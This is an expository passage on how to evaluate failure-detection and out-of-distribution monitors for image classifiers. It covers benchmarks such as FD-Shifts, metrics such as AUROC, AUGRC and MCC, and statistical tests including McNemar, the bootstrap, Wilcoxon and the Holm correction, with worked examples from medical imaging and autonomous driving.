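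## Comparing monitors across models and test sets

Training the base model further can change how many failures a monitor catches, even if the monitor stays the same. So to compare two monitors fairly, an evaluator must run both on the same base model and the same inputs. This is easy if the monitors don't change the model, but some methods retrain it to get better scores, and each retrained model makes different errors.

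### When a method changes the errors it has to detect

A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose we sort a network's ten predictions from most to least suspicious, and the second and fifth are wrong. After an engineer retrains the network, the order stays the same, but the most suspicious prediction is now wrong too. The table compares the two versions. For metrics that need a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm on the three most suspicious predictions.

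| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Detection rate | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Precision | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Accepted errors | 1 | 1 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.060 | 0.065 |

The monitor's scores on four metrics improve only because the model got worse. The new error is easy to detect because it was already at the top of the ranking, and the alarm there, previously false, is now justified. The system still accepts the same seven predictions, one of which is still wrong. AUGRC is slightly worse for the retrained version, as it should be, because it also depends on the model's accuracy.

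If a method changes the base model's predictions, the evaluator should compare whole systems, using AUGRC or reporting accuracy next to failure AUROC. Otherwise, the evaluator should save the predictions once and score every monitor on them. Every monitor should also have the same tuning data, since a monitor tuned on examples of the failures in the test can have an advantage.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

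Jaeger and colleagues set three requirements for testing failure detection, each in response to a pitfall in earlier work. One is that the test must account for the detection method's effect on the classifier.

| Common practice | Pitfall | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring only how well a method ranks errors | A method can gain by making the classifier worse | Use one score for all methods that includes their effect on the classifier |
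| Testing on one source of failure | A method can do well on that source and badly on others | Test on a varied set of realistic failure sources |
| Testing whether a method detects shifts when its purpose is to detect errors | Alarms on correct predictions can count as successes | Use the classifier's actual errors as failure labels |

The FD-Shifts benchmark is designed to meet these requirements and uses six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, everyday photographs from BREEDS, wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and tissue images from several hospitals. Some tests use ordinary images from the same source as the training data. Others add corruptions such as noise or blur, or show a known class in an unfamiliar form, such as tissue from a new hospital. The rest contain new classes, some similar to the known ones and some very different.

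The methods came from several research communities and included softmax confidence, the entropy of the class probabilities, averages over several runs of a network, and networks trained to estimate their own confidence. The main metric was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

For tests on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the classifier had misclassified, because scoring by the shift label would penalize a method for detecting those errors. In the road-sign example, monitor B raises alarms on 110 of the 800 familiar images, and the classifier misread 50 of those 110. Removing all 80 misread familiar images lowers B's false-alarm rate on familiar images from 0.14 to 0.08. The test then no longer measures how well B detects errors on familiar images, so the evaluator has to test that separately.

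Softmax confidence, the simplest method, did best overall. Other methods could beat it on particular tests, but none did so consistently across the range of failures. Traub and colleagues later reran the benchmark and found that the leading methods often changed under AUGRC, so the result depends somewhat on the metric. The result is still strong evidence that many published improvements were specific to the conditions in which researchers tested them.

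### What other benchmarks found

Studies of medical images had similar results. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine confidence scores on familiar images from six types of medical imaging, and none consistently beat a softmax baseline. Methods that improved OOD detection or made the probabilities more accurate did not necessarily detect more errors. In a large 2026 benchmark of biomedical images, no score consistently beat simple baselines either.

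In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) compared softmax confidence with a consistency score in 201 evaluations. The consistency score measures how much a model's prediction changes under six small changes to the image, such as a two-degree rotation or JPEG compression. On unaltered test images, it had a lower average failure AUROC than softmax confidence in every family of models. The gap ranged from 0.016 for networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 to 0.087 for a varied set of 13 models. For one family, the consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

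The researchers proved a result that helps explain this. Before the softmax, a classifier gives each class a raw score. If a small change to the image flips the prediction, then

lead of the top class ≤ √2 × size of the change in the raw scores.

A prediction is most likely to flip when the top two classes were already close, which the classifier's confidence also shows. The consistency score can add information only if wrong predictions move more than correct ones with the same gap between those classes. With the gap held fixed, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

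A consistency score can outperform softmax confidence when something has corrupted the confidence itself. At a low attack strength, the consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while softmax confidence scored 0.37, worse than chance. The consistency score also beat a confidence baseline on images with added noise, but not under other kinds of shift. An attacker who knew about the consistency check could evade it, although far fewer attacks then fooled the classifier.

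*From Misclassifications to Outliers* showed that double scoring can also help with clearly different OOD images. Softmax confidence is therefore a good baseline for errors on ordinary images, but not always the best monitor for other failures.

### The best monitor depends on the base model

A ranking of monitors on one network may not hold on another. Li and colleagues applied four scores to 14 image classifiers and measured the share of OOD images that each score missed at a threshold accepting 95% of familiar images. All four scores use only the classifier's outputs. The table shows the miss rates for four of the classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, with the lowest for each classifier in bold.

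| Base model | Softmax confidence | Largest raw output | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | **0.832** | 0.846 | 0.855 | 0.845 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 0.696 | 0.710 | 0.787 | **0.663** |
| ViT-L/14 CLIP | 0.686 | 0.685 | 0.723 | **0.631** |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 0.562 | **0.448** | 0.450 | 0.469 |

Softmax confidence is the best score for the ResNet-18 and the worst for the DINOv2 model. The model affects the miss rate more than the score does. Changing the score on the ResNet-18 moves the miss rate by at most 0.023, while replacing the ResNet-18 with the DINOv2 model lowers it by at least 0.27 for every score. A paper that tests a new score on a newer network can therefore report a large improvement over older papers even if the new score is no better than the old ones.

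*CORE* (2026), which proposes a new out-of-distribution detector, found that scores based on a classifier's outputs behaved more consistently across architectures than scores based on its internal features. One feature-based method measures the distance to the nearest training images. With many features, a few training images can become the nearest neighbours of very many inputs, which makes unfamiliar inputs look familiar. The severity of this problem depends on the network that produces the features.

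A monitor can instead use features from a separate network. Its scores then stay the same when an engineer retrains the base model, although the errors it should catch still change. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested such monitors on new objects, changed conditions and both together. It then used them to filter images before they reached networks that label road scenes. With stricter filtering, the networks labelled the remaining images notably more accurately, which is evidence that the monitors were removing images the networks handled poorly.

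Even a monitor with its own sensor can lose value as the base model improves. In the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, the laser-based monitor stayed the same through all five stages of the network's training. The next table gives their results in normal traffic. Its last column is the crash rate multiplied by the coverage.

| Training stage | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes prevented per km |
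|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

Between stages 1 and 2, training almost halved the crash rate without the monitor and left coverage unchanged, so the monitored car also crashed about half as often. More training makes the monitored car safer only if the crash rate without the monitor falls by a larger factor than the share of missed crashes rises. From stage 2 to stage 5, that crash rate fell by a factor of 1.72, but coverage also fell, and the share of missed crashes rose from 0.24 to 0.43, a factor of 1.79. The monitored car therefore became slightly less safe, and this happened in all four traffic conditions.

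The false-alarm rate also varied with the network. With twice as many vehicles on the road, it was 0.004 with the network from stage 1 and 0.008 with the one from stage 5. Both error rates depend on the model as well as the monitor, so an evaluator who wants to recommend a monitor for future versions of a model should test it on several versions.

### Random alarms as a baseline

As with safety gains, an evaluator should compare a monitor's detection rate with that of random alarms raised equally often. In the road-sign example, monitors A and B each raise alarms on 22% of the images, so random alarms would catch 22% of the errors. A catches 59% and B catches 70%. C catches 90%, but random alarms raised as often as C's would catch 43%. Subtracting the random baseline leaves 47 percentage points for C and 48 for B, so C no longer leads B.

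Some metrics include this baseline. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1 and can be written as

MCC = (D − F) × √(π(1 − π) / (a(1 − a))),

where D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate, π the failure rate and a the share of inputs that raise an alarm. It is zero when failures and non-failures raise alarms equally often, as they do on average with random alarms.

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) used MCC in an early benchmark of 79 test sets. It tested three monitors, Outside-the-Box, ODIN and ALOOC, on LeNet, a small, old image network. ALOOC tries to reconstruct the input image and raises an alarm if the result is poor. The test sets included new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, changes such as snow or fog, and adversarial attacks. The researchers tuned the monitors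 only on familiar images.

The study concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than random alarms. In the three tests of detecting images from new classes, MCC ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. Results on other tests were erratic. On German road signs, for example, ALOOC scored 0.81 in heavy snow and −0.28 in heavy fog. The monitors also interfered with normal operation, lowering the whole system's MCC on familiar road signs from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64.

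The thresholds probably caused some of these failures. The researchers set ODIN's threshold at the lowest confidence it gave to any training image, which should reject hardly any familiar images. Yet in both new-class tests where German road signs were the familiar data, ODIN rejected at least 99% of the familiar images. Its settings make the 43 class probabilities almost equal, at about 1/43 (0.0233) each, and the threshold was 0.0237. When scores are this close together, a tiny error in the threshold can make ODIN reject nearly every image. The benchmark shows that these monitors were useless as configured, but their scores may still have ranked the images better than chance.

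### How many failures a test needs

The precision of a detection rate depends on the number of failures in the test, not on the total number of inputs. If the test has n_f independent failures,

standard error = √(D(1 − D) / n_f).

Monitor B's detection rate of 0.70 is measured on 200 errors, so its standard error is 0.032 and its 95% margin of error is about 0.06. If only 2% of the 1,000 predictions had been wrong, the rate would have been measured on 20 errors, with a margin of about 0.20. Halving the margin requires four times as many errors. The false-alarm rate is usually more precise because correct predictions are more common than errors. B's false-alarm rate of 0.10 is measured on 800 correct predictions and has a margin of about 0.02.

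Comparing two monitors on the same inputs can be more precise than comparing their separate results. Suppose an updated version of B catches 150 of the 200 errors instead of 140, catching 12 that the old version missed and missing 2 that the old version caught. The separate rates, 0.75 and 0.70, have margins of about 0.06 each, so they look indistinguishable. The 14 disagreements are more informative, because the versions had the same result on the other 186 errors. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only 1.3% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

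To compare two monitors by AUROC, an evaluator can use a paired bootstrap. The evaluator draws inputs at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the test set. The evaluator then computes each monitor's AUROC on this sample and records the difference. Repeating this many times gives a range of plausible differences.

The evaluator must resample independent units. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) studies monitors for a robot controller and recommends resampling whole attempts at a task, because neighbouring steps in an attempt are closely related. Each test condition has 100 attempts, so thousands of recorded steps provide at most 100 independent examples.

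### Comparing many monitors on many datasets

A monitor that outperforms another on one dataset may do worse on the next, and a larger test set does not reduce this uncertainty. Kalita and Singh estimated it by resampling combinations of model and dataset, then repeated runs of each combination, then images within each run. Across the 16 combinations of four convolutional networks and four datasets, the consistency score's average deficit in failure AUROC was 0.057, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.073.

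Softmax confidence won in all 16 combinations, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on them gave a corrected p-value of 0.00012. With only 16 pairs, a two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot give a p-value below 2/2¹⁶, or about 0.00003, however large the differences are. The reported value is four times this minimum, which is what a correction for four comparisons would give. The p-value is therefore strong evidence that softmax confidence was the better score, but the interval is more useful for judging how much better it was.

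When there are more than two monitors, an evaluator can rank them on each dataset and compare their average ranks. Ferreira and colleagues did this with a Friedman test, which checks whether the ranks differ more than chance would explain, followed by a Nemenyi test for each pair. For k monitors and N datasets, the Nemenyi test requires a difference in average rank of

q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N)),

where q is 2.34 for three monitors at the 5% level. With 79 datasets, the average ranks had to differ by about 0.37. ODIN came first most often, but no pair differed by enough. The test also assumes independent datasets, and 76 of the 79 were altered versions of just two image collections, so even a significant result might not have held on other data.

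Traub and colleagues checked the stability of their rankings of 13 confidence scores with a Wilcoxon test on every pair, treating each of the 500 bootstrap samples of a test set as an observation. This makes the differences look more certain than they are, because researchers can create as many samples as they like from the same test images. If one score beats another in 55% of samples, the evidence that it is better is weak. Yet a sign test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.01 with 500 samples and practically zero with 5,000. The share of samples in which each score wins is a better guide to how stable the ranking is.

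The same researchers warn against choosing a method by its average rank alone. A method can beat the one ranked just above it in most samples but have a worse average rank because it does very badly in the rest.

Comparing many pairs also produces false discoveries. Thirteen scores form 78 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about four significant differences on average even if all the scores were equally good. Traub and colleagues used the Holm correction to limit this. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. For three comparisons with p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three differences are significant. If the smallest p-value had been 0.02, none would have been significant, because the procedure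 would have stopped at the first comparison.

### Testing what a new monitor adds

A new monitor can be useful even if it doesn't beat softmax confidence, because an engineer can combine the two. The relevant comparison is then between softmax confidence alone and the combination. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, made this comparison for heatmaps that show which parts of an X-ray influenced a model's decision. These heatmaps could help detect errors if a model is more likely to be wrong when it relied on areas outside the chest.

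They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The baseline estimated confidence by combining how far the model's output was from its decision threshold with how well its outputs agreed on an X-ray and its mirror image. They fitted this combination on half of the NIH test patients, once with a measure of how concentrated the heatmap was on the chest and once without. They then tested both versions on the other NIH patients and on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. The table gives the change in failure AUROC from adding the heatmap measure, with 95% intervals, for cases where the model reported a disease sign.

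| Test data | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | +0.002 (−0.001 to 0.005) | 0.000 (−0.002 to 0.002) |
| Stanford | −0.009 (−0.021 to 0.004) | +0.005 (0.000 to 0.010) |
| Hanoi | −0.023 (−0.032 to −0.016) | +0.002 (−0.004 to 0.007) |

The intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site. This is more informative than a lack of statistical significance, which could mean only that a test was too small. Chapagai and colleagues chose the hypothesis and the main metric before the analysis. They resampled patients where the data identified them, because one patient can have several X-rays.

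The heatmap measure made error detection worse for the convolutional network on the Hanoi data. In the NIH data, a more concentrated heatmap was associated with slightly more errors at the same level of confidence, so the fitted combination used concentration as a sign of error. In the Hanoi data, concentration was associated with fewer errors. A test at the original hospital would have shown that the measure was useless, but not that it could make error detection worse.

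Chapagai and colleagues also refitted the combination with labels from each hospital. This corrected the direction in Hanoi but gave no clear improvement for disease signs that the model reported. It helped with signs that the model missed, raising failure AUROC by 0.030 and 0.052 for the two models at Stanford. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to get that benefit, and the researchers think those cases would be better used to adjust the thresholds and confidence scores.
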